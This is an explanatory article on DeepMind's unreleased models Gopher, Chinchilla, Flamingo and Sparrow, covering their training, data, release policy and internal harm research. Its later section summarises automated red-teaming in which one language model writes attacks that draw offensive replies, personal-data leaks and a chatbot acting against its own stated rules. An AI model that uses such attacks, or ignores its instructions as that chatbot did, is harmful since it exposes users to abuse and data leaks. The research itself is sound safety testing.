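# DeepMind's Unreleased Models: Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo and Sparrow

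## The four systems and what it meant not to release them

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Google bought it in 2014, and since 2015 it has belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Between December 2021 and September 2022 it announced four systems: Gopher and Chinchilla, which predict and write text; Flamingo, which answers questions about pictures and videos; and Sparrow, a chatbot. The first three were among the strongest models of their time. DeepMind described all four systems in long technical papers but did not give the public access to any of them.

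DeepMind deliberately published detailed papers on how the systems worked but kept the systems themselves. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, warned in January 2023 against moving fast and breaking things. The effect of this policy depends on what a model consists of, because a developer can release some parts of a model and withhold others.

### How a language model works

*Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), the post that announced Gopher, defined language models as "systems that predict and generate text". Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list, which has 32,000 entries for Gopher. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each entry on the list comes next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely entries, adds it to the text and runs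 the model again.

The Gopher paper, by Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of these single steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ is the second, and the vertical bar means "given". A model is good in this sense if it assigns high probabilities to text that people wrote.

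Training raises those probabilities. The model receives a stretch of real text, up to 2,048 tokens in Gopher's case, and at each position it gives some probability to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the larger the error, which researchers call the loss. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, a quarter gives two bits, and one in 1,024 gives ten. An algorithm then adjusts each of the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss. Gopher's developers updated these numbers once for every three million tokens at first and once for every six million later, until the model had gone through 300 billion tokens, which comes to between 50,000 and 100,000 updates.

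The internal numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and Gopher has 280 billion of them. They start out random, and by the end of training they hold practically everything that distinguishes the model from an untrained one. The program around them is short by comparison, and its basic design, the Transformer, had been public since 2017. So anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. DeepMind stored each of Gopher's parameters in two bytes, so the file is about 560 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than thirty of the chip cores used to train it.

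The cost of training is usually counted in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the total, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For Gopher the rule gives 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or about 5.0 × 10²³. DeepMind's own count was a little higher, at 5.76 × 10²³, the figure that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used when they planned Chinchilla. Because N and D enter as a product, the same money can buy a large model that reads little or a smaller one that reads more. A model is compute-optimal when its mix of the two gives the lowest loss for the budget, and finding that mix was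 the purpose of the Chinchilla project.

### From predicting text to answering people

This training produces a base model, which continues text. Nothing in the procedure rewards it for being truthful or polite, and if the most likely continuation of a question is another question, it will produce another question. Rae and colleagues conceded that predicting text is "only an approximation to any specific goal or application".

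There are easy ways around this that don't change the model's weights. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples before the real task, and the model continues the pattern. DeepMind tested Gopher this way on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that researchers used to compare language models. The researchers gave Gopher five solved questions followed by the one being tested, and took the option it rated most probable as its answer. A prompt can also start with a page of sample conversation between a user and a well-behaved assistant, and a base model will then continue writing the assistant's part. DeepMind's first chatbots were base models prompted in this way.

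Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights. The developer continues training the base model on a narrower set of examples, such as good answers to questions. This costs far less than the original training, but it requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service that their owner chooses to offer.

Sparrow needed a less direct kind of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) explains that for many tasks no program can compute whether the system has done well. People can often tell, and *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), DeepMind's announcement of Sparrow, describes how the team used their judgement. Participants saw several answers to the same question and picked the one they liked most. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict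 those choices, so that it could score new answers with no person present. The chatbot then produced many answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's weights to favour the kind of answer that scored well. Participants then judged the improved chatbot's answers, and the cycle repeated.

A developer that uses RLHF can separately publish or withhold the finished chatbot, the reward models and the human ratings used to train those reward models.

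### Ways of sharing a model

In 2021 the most open way to release a model was to put its weights on the internet for anyone to download. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, after holding back the larger versions for some months. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it, inspect its internal workings and repeat the tests in the developer's paper. They can also train away any restraints the developer built in, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

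A developer could instead keep the weights on its own computers and offer an interface, a service that accepts text from a customer's program and returns the model's continuation. The developer can charge for this, decide who can use it, watch for misuse and cut people off. Customers can test the model on their own questions, which allows a good deal of independent checking, but they cannot look at the weights.

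The remaining option was to make the model publication-only, meaning that the developer describes it in a paper but gives outsiders neither the weights nor a way to use it. Readers learn how the developer built the model and how it scored, but they cannot check the scores unless they can afford to build a copy.

Papers also differ in how much they disclose. A developer can release a model's weights, training data or code without the others. DeepMind collected Gopher's training text itself, named it MassiveText, and filled in a standard questionnaire about it for the Gopher paper. In it, DeepMind said that it would not share the dataset outside the organisation and that the software used to clean it was not available, although the paper describes the cleaning steps in prose.

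OpenAI had taken the middle course in 2020 with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. It published a paper and kept the weights private, but let outsiders use the model through an interface, at first by application and later for a fee. Google, DeepMind's sister company, published papers on its large language models LaMDA and PaLM in 2022 but kept the models internal. So DeepMind's practice was stricter than OpenAI's and close to that of the rest of Alphabet.

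### The four systems side by side

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Flamingo | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Predicts and writes text | Predicts and writes text | Writes text in response to a mix of text, images and video | Holds a conversation, answers questions, looks up evidence with Google Search |
| Announced | 8 December 2021 | March 2022 | April 2022 | 22 September 2022 |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 80 billion | 70 billion |
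| Training data | 300 billion tokens of MassiveText: web pages, books, news, code, Wikipedia | 1.4 trillion tokens of MassiveText | Added to Chinchilla's: 43 million web pages with images, 2.1 billion captioned images, 27 million short captioned videos | Added to Chinchilla's: about 73,000 comparisons between answers, 14,576 conversations rated against written rules |
| Published | Design, training settings, make-up of the data, results on 152 tasks, model card | Rule for dividing a computing budget, results of more than 400 training runs, model card | Design with pseudo-code, training recipe, results on 16 main benchmarks, model card | All 23 rules, prompts, training settings, sample conversations including failures |
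| Kept | Weights, MassiveText, filtering software | Weights, MassiveText | Weights, code, the datasets collected for it | Weights of the chatbot and of its reward models |

These were not the largest models of their time. Gopher had twice as many parameters as LaMDA, which had 137 billion, and over one and a half times as many as GPT-3, but Microsoft and Nvidia had announced the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG before Gopher became public. Parameter count is also a poor way to rank models. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, soon beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on most tests.

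DeepMind was more explicit about some refusals than others. A model card is a standard form that states a model's purpose, permitted users and known faults. The cards for Gopher and Chinchilla both name DeepMind's researchers as the intended users and rule out public access. Flamingo's card doesn't specify who may use the model, but it does limit the model to research. A checklist attached to the *Flamingo* paper (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for not supplying what others would need to reproduce the results: "The code and the data are proprietary." That reason is commercial, or at least legal, and doesn't mention safety. Sparrow's announcement presented the chatbot as "a research model and proof of concept", which implies that nobody should expect a product but doesn't rule one out.

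### How each system builds on the one before

Chinchilla built on Gopher but contains none of its weights. Hoffmann and colleagues asked what model they could have trained by using Gopher's computing budget differently. They kept the budget, the dataset and nearly the same design, but cut the number of parameters to a quarter and trained on more than four times as many tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla (6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion), close to the 5.0 × 10²³ it gives for Gopher. DeepMind had to use that much computing again to train Chinchilla, but it could reuse the knowledge, prepared dataset and working training system it had from Gopher.

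Flamingo and Sparrow depend on Chinchilla much more directly, because both contain it. To make Flamingo, Alayrac and colleagues froze the weights of the finished 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla so that further training could not change them. They added a separate frozen network that turns images into numbers, and trained new layers in between to feed those numbers into the language model. Almost 90 per cent of the full Flamingo's weights stayed unchanged during this training. Even so, the largest run used 1,536 of Google's AI chips for 15 days.

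Glaese and colleagues also began with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and their first version of Sparrow was that model prompted with a sample conversation. During reinforcement learning they froze 64 of its 80 layers and trained only the rest. The reward models, which scored Sparrow's responses, also started from Chinchilla's weights before the team trained them on human ratings.

Because Flamingo and Sparrow were both built on Chinchilla, DeepMind's decision not to release Chinchilla mattered more than the table suggests. DeepMind's own staff could build on it at once; Flamingo's model card has the same date as Chinchilla's, March 2022. An outside group that wanted to repeat Flamingo or Sparrow as described would first have had to train its own Chinchilla, using nearly 6 × 10²³ operations and without MassiveText, or substitute another language model.

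## Gopher: a language model announced a year after it was trained

DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 and announced it on 8 December 2021. The paper it published that day is more than a hundred pages long and gives the dates of the training run and the make-up of the data, but it doesn't explain the delay.

### The training text

Rae and colleagues collected MassiveText over several months of 2020. It holds 2.35 billion documents, or 10.5 terabytes, nearly all of it English or program code. Training used 300 billion tokens, 12.8 per cent of the total. The team set a share for each source rather than sampling in proportion to size. It chose the shares after trying seven mixes and measuring how well the resulting models predicted text from four test collections.

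| Source | Documents | Tokens available | Share of training | Part of the source used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages DeepMind gathered itself) | 604 million | 506 billion | 48% | 28% |
| Books | 4 million | 560 billion | 27% | 14% |
| C4 (a public collection of web pages) | 361 million | 182 billion | 10% | 16% |
| News | 1.1 billion | 676 billion | 10% | 4% |
| GitHub (program code) | 142 million | 422 billion | 3% | 2% |
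| Wikipedia | 6 million | 4 billion | 2% | all, about one and a half times |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For example, 48 per cent of 300 billion is 144 billion tokens, out of the 506 billion in MassiveWeb.

Most web pages are poor training material, so MassiveWeb needed the most cleaning. A program first dropped pages that Google's SafeSearch filter had flagged as explicit. It then applied some rather crude rules, keeping a page only if it had between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of three to ten characters, and at least two of eight very common English words, such as "the" and "with". Other rules removed pages full of repeated lines or phrases. The team also deleted near-copies from every source except Wikipedia and GitHub. To find them, a program listed the runs of 13 words in each document. If two documents shared more than 80 per cent of all the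 runs found in either, it removed one at random.

Other laboratories had trained classifiers to pick out pages that resembled Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to. Rae and colleagues avoided this because such a filter could also remove dialects and styles that Wikipedia's editors don't use. To check their own rules, they trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on small samples of the text taken after each stage of cleaning. The quality rules improved the models a lot, and removing copies improved them further. The paper gives every threshold, so another team could write the same filter but would not get the same pages.

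### Training six models

Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was the largest of six models. The others have 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion. DeepMind trained all six on 300 billion tokens from the same mix of data, so readers can attribute most of the differences between them to size. But Gopher is about forty times larger than the next model, so the comparison can't show at what size between the two an ability appeared.

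DeepMind needed 32 of Google's TPUv3 chips, which are processors designed for neural networks, to train the 1.4-billion-parameter model. It trained Gopher on 4,096 of them for 920 hours (38 days) in November and December 2020, at a Google data centre in Georgia.

Memory was the main engineering problem. The algorithm that adjusts the weights keeps two running averages for every parameter. Each parameter takes two bytes and each average takes four, so training needs ten bytes per parameter, or about 2.8 terabytes in all. One chip core holds only about 17 gigabytes, so the team spread the model over several pods, which are clusters of up to 1,024 chips. Each pod held a block of successive layers and passed its results to the next. Within a pod, chips shared the arithmetic of each layer, and separate groups of chips worked on different pieces of text.

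Even then the chips could not store all their intermediate results. They discarded many and recomputed them when needed, which took 17 per cent of the running time. Counting this repeated work, Rae and colleagues put the training run at 6.3 × 10²³ operations, somewhat above the totals given earlier.

DeepMind also estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from training Gopher. At 283 watts each, 4,096 chips running for 920 hours use about 1,070 megawatt-hours. The data centre added 8 per cent for cooling and other overheads, and its electricity supply emitted 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which gives 380 tonnes. DeepMind compared this with 552 tonnes for GPT-3 and roughly 300 for a passenger jet's round trip between London and New York.

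An appendix on lessons learned describes a mistake in how the team stored Gopher's weights. To save memory, the team used a two-byte format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Late in training the adjustments are tiny, and when a computer adds a tiny number to a much larger one in this format, the sum rounds back to the larger number. The team had tried to prevent this by rounding up or down at random, so that small adjustments would count on average. Afterwards it found that parameters in many of Gopher's layers had still stayed the same for many steps. In tests on the 417-million-parameter model, keeping a four-byte copy of the weights just for making the adjustments fixed the problem, and Rae and colleagues recommended this to other groups. The mistake probably left Gopher a little weaker than it should have been. Gopher had also been trained on too little text for its size,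 as DeepMind's Chinchilla team soon found.

### Results

Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks. Published scores for earlier language models existed for 124 of these, and Gopher beat the best earlier score on 100. More than half of those wins came from MMLU, where Gopher beat GPT-3 on 55 of 57 subjects. It led on about two thirds of the other 67 tasks, which is still a strong result.

The most striking gain came on RACE-h, a high-school multiple-choice reading exam. Gopher answered 71.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The previous best for a language model was 47.9 per cent, by Megatron-Turing NLG, which has nearly twice as many parameters. The table shows the six models' scores on this exam and on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage.

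| Parameters | Layers | LAMBADA | RACE-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 8 | 30.1% | not given |
| 117 million | 12 | 41.2% | not given |
| 417 million | 12 | 51.9% | 27.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 62.1% | 26.0% |
| 7.1 billion | 32 | 68.5% | 30.6% |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 80 | 74.5% | 71.6% |

Each larger model does somewhat better than the last on LAMBADA, but on RACE-h the smaller models hardly improve on the 25 per cent that guessing would give, and then Gopher does far better. Nobody could have predicted Gopher's improvement on RACE-h from the 7.1-billion-parameter model's scores alone.

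*DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* (Kahn, 2021), *Fortune*'s report on the launch, also put the reading result in its headline. Whether that description is accurate depends on which humans Gopher is compared with. Paid crowd workers had scored 69.4 per cent on RACE-h, slightly below Gopher, but the ceiling for careful readers on unambiguous questions was 94.2 per cent. A system built from ALBERT, a language model with 223 million parameters, had already reached 90.5 per cent after fine-tuning on RACE's own practice questions. Gopher's achievement was to do fairly well without such training.

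Gopher averaged 60.0 per cent on MMLU, against 43.9 for GPT-3 and 48.9 for UnifiedQA, a smaller model fine-tuned to answer questions. MMLU's creators estimated that experts in each subject would average 89.8 per cent. Rae and colleagues wrote that Gopher "almost halves" the gap between GPT-3 and the experts, but by their own figures it closed 16.1 of the 45.9 points, or about a third.

Gopher did best in subjects that depend on knowing many facts. It scored 84 per cent in each of world religions, sociology, and high-school government and politics. In abstract algebra it scored 25.0 per cent, the result expected from guessing among four options, while the smaller 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 28.0. In high-school mathematics Gopher scored 23.7 per cent. Its results on logic puzzles were similar. Across all 152 tasks, Gopher improved on the best of the smaller models by more than a quarter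 on 79 tasks, by less on 57, and not at all on 16. Rae and colleagues concluded that for some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning it was "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

Another paper from the same day described RETRO, a language model that looks up related passages in a database of two trillion tokens while it predicts text. Kahn reported that with 7 billion parameters it matched the performance of GPT-3, which is 25 times larger. Researchers could also see which passages it had used.

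Gopher's scores could be inflated if its training text contained test questions and their answers. Rae and colleagues removed documents that closely resembled four of their test collections, but did not do this for MMLU or for BIG-bench, a large set of tasks by many contributors. They regarded both as newer than MassiveText, although MMLU had been online since September 2020, two months before DeepMind gathered its web pages. They warned that some leakage was possible and relied on the breadth of the testing to even out its effect. This is reasonable, and leakage is unlikely to explain a lead in 55 subjects, but an outsider would have to search MassiveText to be sure.

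Newer models have surpassed all these scores. The best passed the experts' 89.8 per cent on MMLU some time ago, so the exam is now of little use for telling them apart. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with about 12,000 questions, leading models score above 87 per cent, according to VentureBeat, citing Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Mathematics is no longer a weakness either, and the best models now solve nearly every problem on competition papers far harder than MMLU's high-school questions.

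### The model card and the data sheet

Two standard forms at the back of the paper contain most of what DeepMind disclosed about who could use Gopher and where its data came from. One of them, the model card, gives the model's date as December 2020. It states, "We will not make this model available publicly," but gives no reason for keeping Gopher to DeepMind's own researchers.

The intended uses are all research, including work on translation and question answering, on fairness and safety, on the limits of large language models, and on how such models might contribute to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as adaptable as a person. DeepMind ruled out harmful or deceitful uses and warned against building any application on Gopher without further work on safety and fairness. Since Gopher was not released, that warning could apply only to DeepMind itself, and perhaps Google. The card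 also gives an email address for feedback on the model, though outsiders could base their feedback only on the paper.

The data sheet in which DeepMind refused to share MassiveText also includes a question about whether the collection had any ethical review. DeepMind answered "No" and gave no explanation. It had gathered 604 million web pages, 1.1 billion news documents and 4 million books without a formal review. Few laboratories reviewed their training text this way in 2020, and DeepMind could have left the question out. Still, the answer is awkward given that, at the launch, the company's ethics researchers presented a long study of the risks of language models, and one of them, Iason Gabriel, told Kahn that DeepMind took responsible innovation seriously.

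The two forms also give different impressions about privacy. In the data sheet, DeepMind answered "No" when asked whether the text contained anything that might be considered confidential. In the model card, it wrote that the data probably included personal information. Both can be true, since a person's address may be on a public website and therefore not confidential in the ordinary sense. But someone who read only the data sheet would be reassured, and nobody outside DeepMind could count the addresses or phone numbers in the dataset without access to it.

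DeepMind collected the web pages and the code in November 2020. Training took 920 hours and ended by 31 December, so it must have started by 23 November. The team therefore seems to have gathered, cleaned and packaged the last of the data in about three weeks before starting the most expensive training run the company had described up to that time.

### The year between training and announcement

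DeepMind does not appear to have explained the delay. The paper gives the dates without comment. In the announcement, Rae and colleagues promised that the company would remain "cautious and thoughtful" and would be open about its models' limitations, but they did not mention that Gopher was a year old. Kahn's report did not mention this either. It quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, who was asked about commercial plans for Gopher and said, "That's not the focus right now," so the company was probably not waiting for a product launch.

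There are some signs of what the staff were doing in that year. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asks Gopher who won the 2021 women's US Open, a tournament that ended in September. The reference list includes web pages that the team opened on 7 October. BIG-bench, which supplied 62 of the 152 tasks, was still in preparation in 2021. The team also tested the models for toxic language and bias, and experimented with shrinking them and training them more efficiently, though most of these experiments had only modest success. This work could easily have filled a year for a group of about eighty authors.

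All the tests of Gopher together took 0.75 per cent as much arithmetic as training it. At the pace of the training run, the same chips would have finished them in about seven hours, so computing time was not the obstacle to announcing the model sooner.

The long study may explain why the paper came late, but not why DeepMind didn't announce the model sooner. Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021 with a few early scores and published the full analysis later. DeepMind may have wanted to finish the safety work before drawing attention to the model, or to avoid alerting competitors, or it may have had a habit of announcing research only when the paper was done. Nothing in the record makes one of these explanations more likely than the others.

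### A forecast made without Gopher

The delay had at least one effect that can be put in numbers. In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One question asked for the best MMLU score that anyone would have achieved by the end of June in each of the next four years. In September 2021 the average forecast was 57.1 per cent for June 2022 and 63.4 per cent for June 2023. (Rae and colleagues give the number of forecasters as 73 in one place and 77 in another.)

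By then, DeepMind's model that could score 60.0 per cent was nine months old. Its weights had not changed since December 2020 and the test involved no further training, so the forecasters were trying to estimate when AI would pass a point it had already passed.

A straight line between the forecasters' two averages reaches 60.0 per cent in the middle of December 2022, two years after DeepMind finished training Gopher and one year after it published the result. So about half of the error came from the forecasters' caution, since they expected the published record to improve more slowly than it did. The other half was the year in which DeepMind had the model but had not announced it, and the forecasters could not have removed that half by using the public evidence more skilfully.

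Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a question page on another forecasting site, records that the best published score by the end of June 2022 was 67.5 per cent, well outside the range that forecasters had thought likely. Chinchilla, which DeepMind had announced in March, achieved that score. In September 2021 the best published score was UnifiedQA's 48.9 per cent, so the average forecast of 57.1 implied a gain of 8.2 points in about nine months. If the forecasters had known of Gopher and added the same 8.2 points to its 60.0, they would have predicted 68.2, less than a point above the actual score.

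This calculation is only suggestive. Gains may get harder as scores rise, and forecasters who started from GPT-3's 43.9 per cent expected a larger gain, which would have brought their forecast to about 73 per cent if added to Gopher's score. But with either calculation, the actual score would not have been surprisingly high. Much of the forecasters' apparent underestimate of the pace of progress came from not knowing how well models already performed.

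Undisclosed models also affect forecasts. People often predict AI progress by plotting scores against dates, nearly always publication dates, and extending the line. If every laboratory waited a year to publish, the line would sit a year too far to the right but have the correct slope. If some wait a month and others a year, the slope is wrong too, and nobody outside the laboratories can correct it without knowing the training dates. DeepMind eventually disclosed Gopher's training dates, so forecasters can make the correction for that model.

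Predicting the best published score also means guessing both what laboratories can do and what they will choose to reveal. A forecaster who correctly suspected in September 2021 that a laboratory had a better model would still have lost money if the laboratory had kept quiet until July 2022. A government that wants to know what AI can already do has to separate the two, which this kind of forecast doesn't do.

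The paper gives no date for the MMLU test, so DeepMind may or may not have known the score of 60 per cent while the forecasters worked. The exam had been available since before the training run began, so the team could have run it in the first days of 2021 or waited until the autumn. If it waited, nobody inside or outside the company knew the score in September. The test used about one ten-thousandth of the arithmetic of the training run, which would have taken the same chips less than six minutes.

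## Research on Gopher's harms, done inside DeepMind

DeepMind's researchers had Gopher's weights, its training text and plenty of computing time, so they could look for faults in ways that outsiders could not. In papers published between December 2021 and March 2022, they catalogued the harms that language models might cause, tested Gopher for some of them, introduced an automatic method for provoking bad replies, and described a version of Gopher that quotes its sources.

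### A catalogue of 21 risks

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a long study that DeepMind presented at Gopher's launch, catalogues 21 risks in six areas. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, three of them also at universities. They began in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021. They collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender, and from news stories and reports by civil society groups, then added some from their own experience.

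| Area | Risks | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | Asked what a family is, a model describes only a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | 3 | The model reveals private or dangerous facts that it has stored or can infer | A model gives out a named person's home address and phone number |
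| Misinformation | 3 | The model gives false statements a high probability | A model tells someone with the symptoms of an aneurysm that they probably have a hangover |
| Malicious uses | 4 | People use the model to do harm on purpose | A model writes an email in the voice of a relative to get someone's bank details |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | People trust a chatbot too much or treat it as a person | A chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist |
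| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Machine-written work takes income from people in creative jobs |

Weidinger and colleagues invented the first five examples as illustrations, but they also noted whether anyone had seen each risk in practice. They classed eight of the ten risks in the first three areas as observed, and all four malicious uses as only anticipated.

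Much of the catalogue's evidence came from systems that people other than their developers had been able to use. Other researchers had found that GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases. The chatbot Lee Luda had given users names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. So the catalogue hardly depended on Gopher, and a group without its own large model could probably have written most of it.

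The study leaves out the benefits of language models, the working conditions of people who label data, and any risk that depends on abilities still several years away. Weidinger and colleagues listed restricting access to a model as a possible remedy, but they also counted many people's lack of access to these models as a harm. Keeping Gopher private therefore reduced some of the 21 risks and increased another.

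### Toxicity and bias

Rae and colleagues tested Gopher and its five smaller versions mainly for harms in the first area. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. They took about 10,000 sentence openings from a public collection of web text and had each model continue each opening 25 times.

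The larger models matched the tone of the prompt more closely. When the prompt was toxic, their continuations were more toxic than the small models', although the effect levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. This is to be expected from training on prediction, since a hostile sentence on the web is usually followed by more hostility, and a better model predicts that more accurately. Without a prompt, toxicity was low at every model size, and slightly lower than in the training text.

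The same ability made Gopher better at recognising abuse. Rae and colleagues showed the models up to 20 labelled comments and asked them to judge new ones. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the smaller models scored about that or lower. Gopher scored about 0.76, still well below classifiers built for the job (Perspective API's developers report 0.97 on their own test). Its judgements were also biased against some of the groups mentioned in the comments.

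Larger models were not reliably less biased. In one test, the researchers gave the models openings such as "The [occupation] was a" and compared how likely male and female words were to come next. Gender bias showed no consistent relationship with model size. The measurement was also fragile, because changing "was" to "is" altered the trend, and counting only "male" and "female" made the bias look much smaller than counting a long list of gendered words. In another test, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Larger models did better overall, but models of every size did worse when the right answer went against a stereotype about who does which job.

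A third test measured how positive the models' sentences were about different countries, religions, races and occupations, again with no clear trend. It isn't obvious what an unbiased result would be. Gopher often used words like "flee" and "escape" when writing about Syria, and Rae and colleagues pointed out that making a model equally positive about every country could erase history.

The result on dialect is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a classifier or a judgement about what the model ought to say. The researchers measured how well each model predicted tweets in African American English and in English more typical of white Americans. Every model did worse on the tweets in African American English. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap remained. A product built on Gopher would probably have worked less well for people who write in that dialect.

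### Gopher as a chatbot

Rae and colleagues turned Gopher into a chatbot with a prompt of about 800 tokens, which took up about 40 per cent of its context window. The prompt described an assistant that was "respectful, polite and inclusive" and included a sample conversation the researchers had written.

Prompting the models to be polite changed how toxicity varied with size. The team put 2,000 questions to the prompted models, split evenly across four levels of toxicity, and collected 25 replies to each question. Replies did not become more toxic as the models grew. From 117 million parameters upwards, they tended to become slightly less toxic, except in answer to the most toxic questions. Rae and colleagues suggested that larger models follow the prompt better, including its request for politeness. Anthropic, another AI company, had found the same with its own models.

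The team then fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of text laid out like an interview, with two speakers taking turns. A program had found this text in MassiveWeb, a collection of web pages that Gopher had already been trained on. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred the fine-tuned chatbot 50 per cent of the time, plus or minus four points. Both versions had the hand-written prompt, so the experiment shows only that this training added nothing noticeable to the prompt. The way two people talk in an interview may also have little to do with what users want from an assistant. The result is weak evidence about fine-tuning on human judgements, which DeepMind tried next.

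The chatbot was polite but inaccurate. In the sample conversation about the 2021 US Open, it named the wrong winner, made two more mistakes, and then told the user that it was certain of all its answers.

### Using one model to attack another

Rae and colleagues had only tested the chatbot on a fixed set of questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues looked for questions that would make it give harmful answers. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. People usually write the attacks by hand, which is expensive and limits variety, so Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write them.

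Gopher first generated 500,000 different questions that might open a conversation, and the chatbot version of Gopher answered each one. A third model, the 1.4-billion-parameter member of the Gopher family, then classified each answer as offensive or not. It had been fine-tuned on conversations in which paid participants tried to provoke chatbots.

The judge flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7 per cent. In these, the chatbot insulted its users and other people, repeated discriminatory jokes, made sexual remarks and went along with unethical suggestions. Some of the questions that led to these replies were offensive, but others were innocent. Occasionally the chatbot mentioned that its instructions forbade something and then did it anyway.

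Perez and colleagues made the attacks much more effective with reinforcement learning, rewarding each question that drew an offensive reply. The strongest version succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the same word because it repeatedly exploited one weakness. A version with milder training was about as effective and varied as the paid human attackers. The two approaches also found different things, as 37 of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies never appeared in the human attackers' conversations.

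The researchers could trace some faults to their source because they had access to MassiveText, Gopher's training data. One joke about dyslexic people appeared in MassiveText 546 times. They also searched the replies for runs of 13 words copied from the training data and found them in 1,709 replies. In 821 of these, the copied words occurred only once in MassiveText, so Gopher could memorise a passage that wasn't repeated across many documents. Many copied passages were famous quotations, but in one reply the chatbot listed a blogger's favourite books as its own.

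Perez and colleagues looked for leaks of personal details by generating 100,000 questions about each kind of detail and comparing the replies with the training text.

| Kind of detail | Replies containing one | Different ones | Of these, found in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| US Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |

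The chatbot made up most of the details. About 200 of the 479 real phone numbers belonged to helplines, which the chatbot sometimes gave out in the wrong context, but others were private mobile numbers. Of the 32 Social Security numbers, 31 were obviously fake and one may have been real. These figures are a minimum for the personal information in the training text, because they count only what the chatbot repeated.

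Another experiment searched for groups that the chatbot tended to insult. Gopher generated both the group names and the questions, so the search could include groups that the researchers had not thought of. The chatbot was often offensive about white men and other majority groups, and favourable towards Jains and Sufi Muslims. Perez and colleagues attributed this to the prompt, which calls for respect and inclusiveness and may have biased the chatbot towards minorities whose values seemed to match.

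In longer conversations, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the attack went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely. This suggests that such conversations should be ended early.

All the counts of offensive replies depend on the judge, which flags some harmless replies and misses some offensive ones. The judge also came from the same model family as the attacker and the chatbot, so the three may have shared some blind spots. A larger limitation is that the work mostly found faults without fixing them. Perez and colleagues suggested deleting documents from the training text, blocking certain phrases, rewriting the prompt and training the chatbot against its bad replies, but left most of this to future work.

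Seven months later, Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), which tested models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and released 38,961 attacks for others to study. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with RLHF, but not if they had only been given a prompt. The results suggest that Gopher's hand-written prompt was a weak defence and that making the model larger would not have strengthened it. By then DeepMind was using RLHF and adversarial testing together on Sparrow.

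### Teaching Gopher to quote evidence

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) addressed the chatbot's other weakness, its confident mistakes. They trained Gopher to give a short quotation with each answer so that readers could check the answer, and called the result GopherCite.

When someone asks GopherCite a question, a program sends it to Google Search and gives the model text from the pages it finds. The model then writes an answer, a page title and a quotation in a fixed format. As the model writes the quotation, the software can restrict it to text that appears word for word on the page. This restriction prevents GopherCite from making up a quotation, but the model can still choose a misleading one or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

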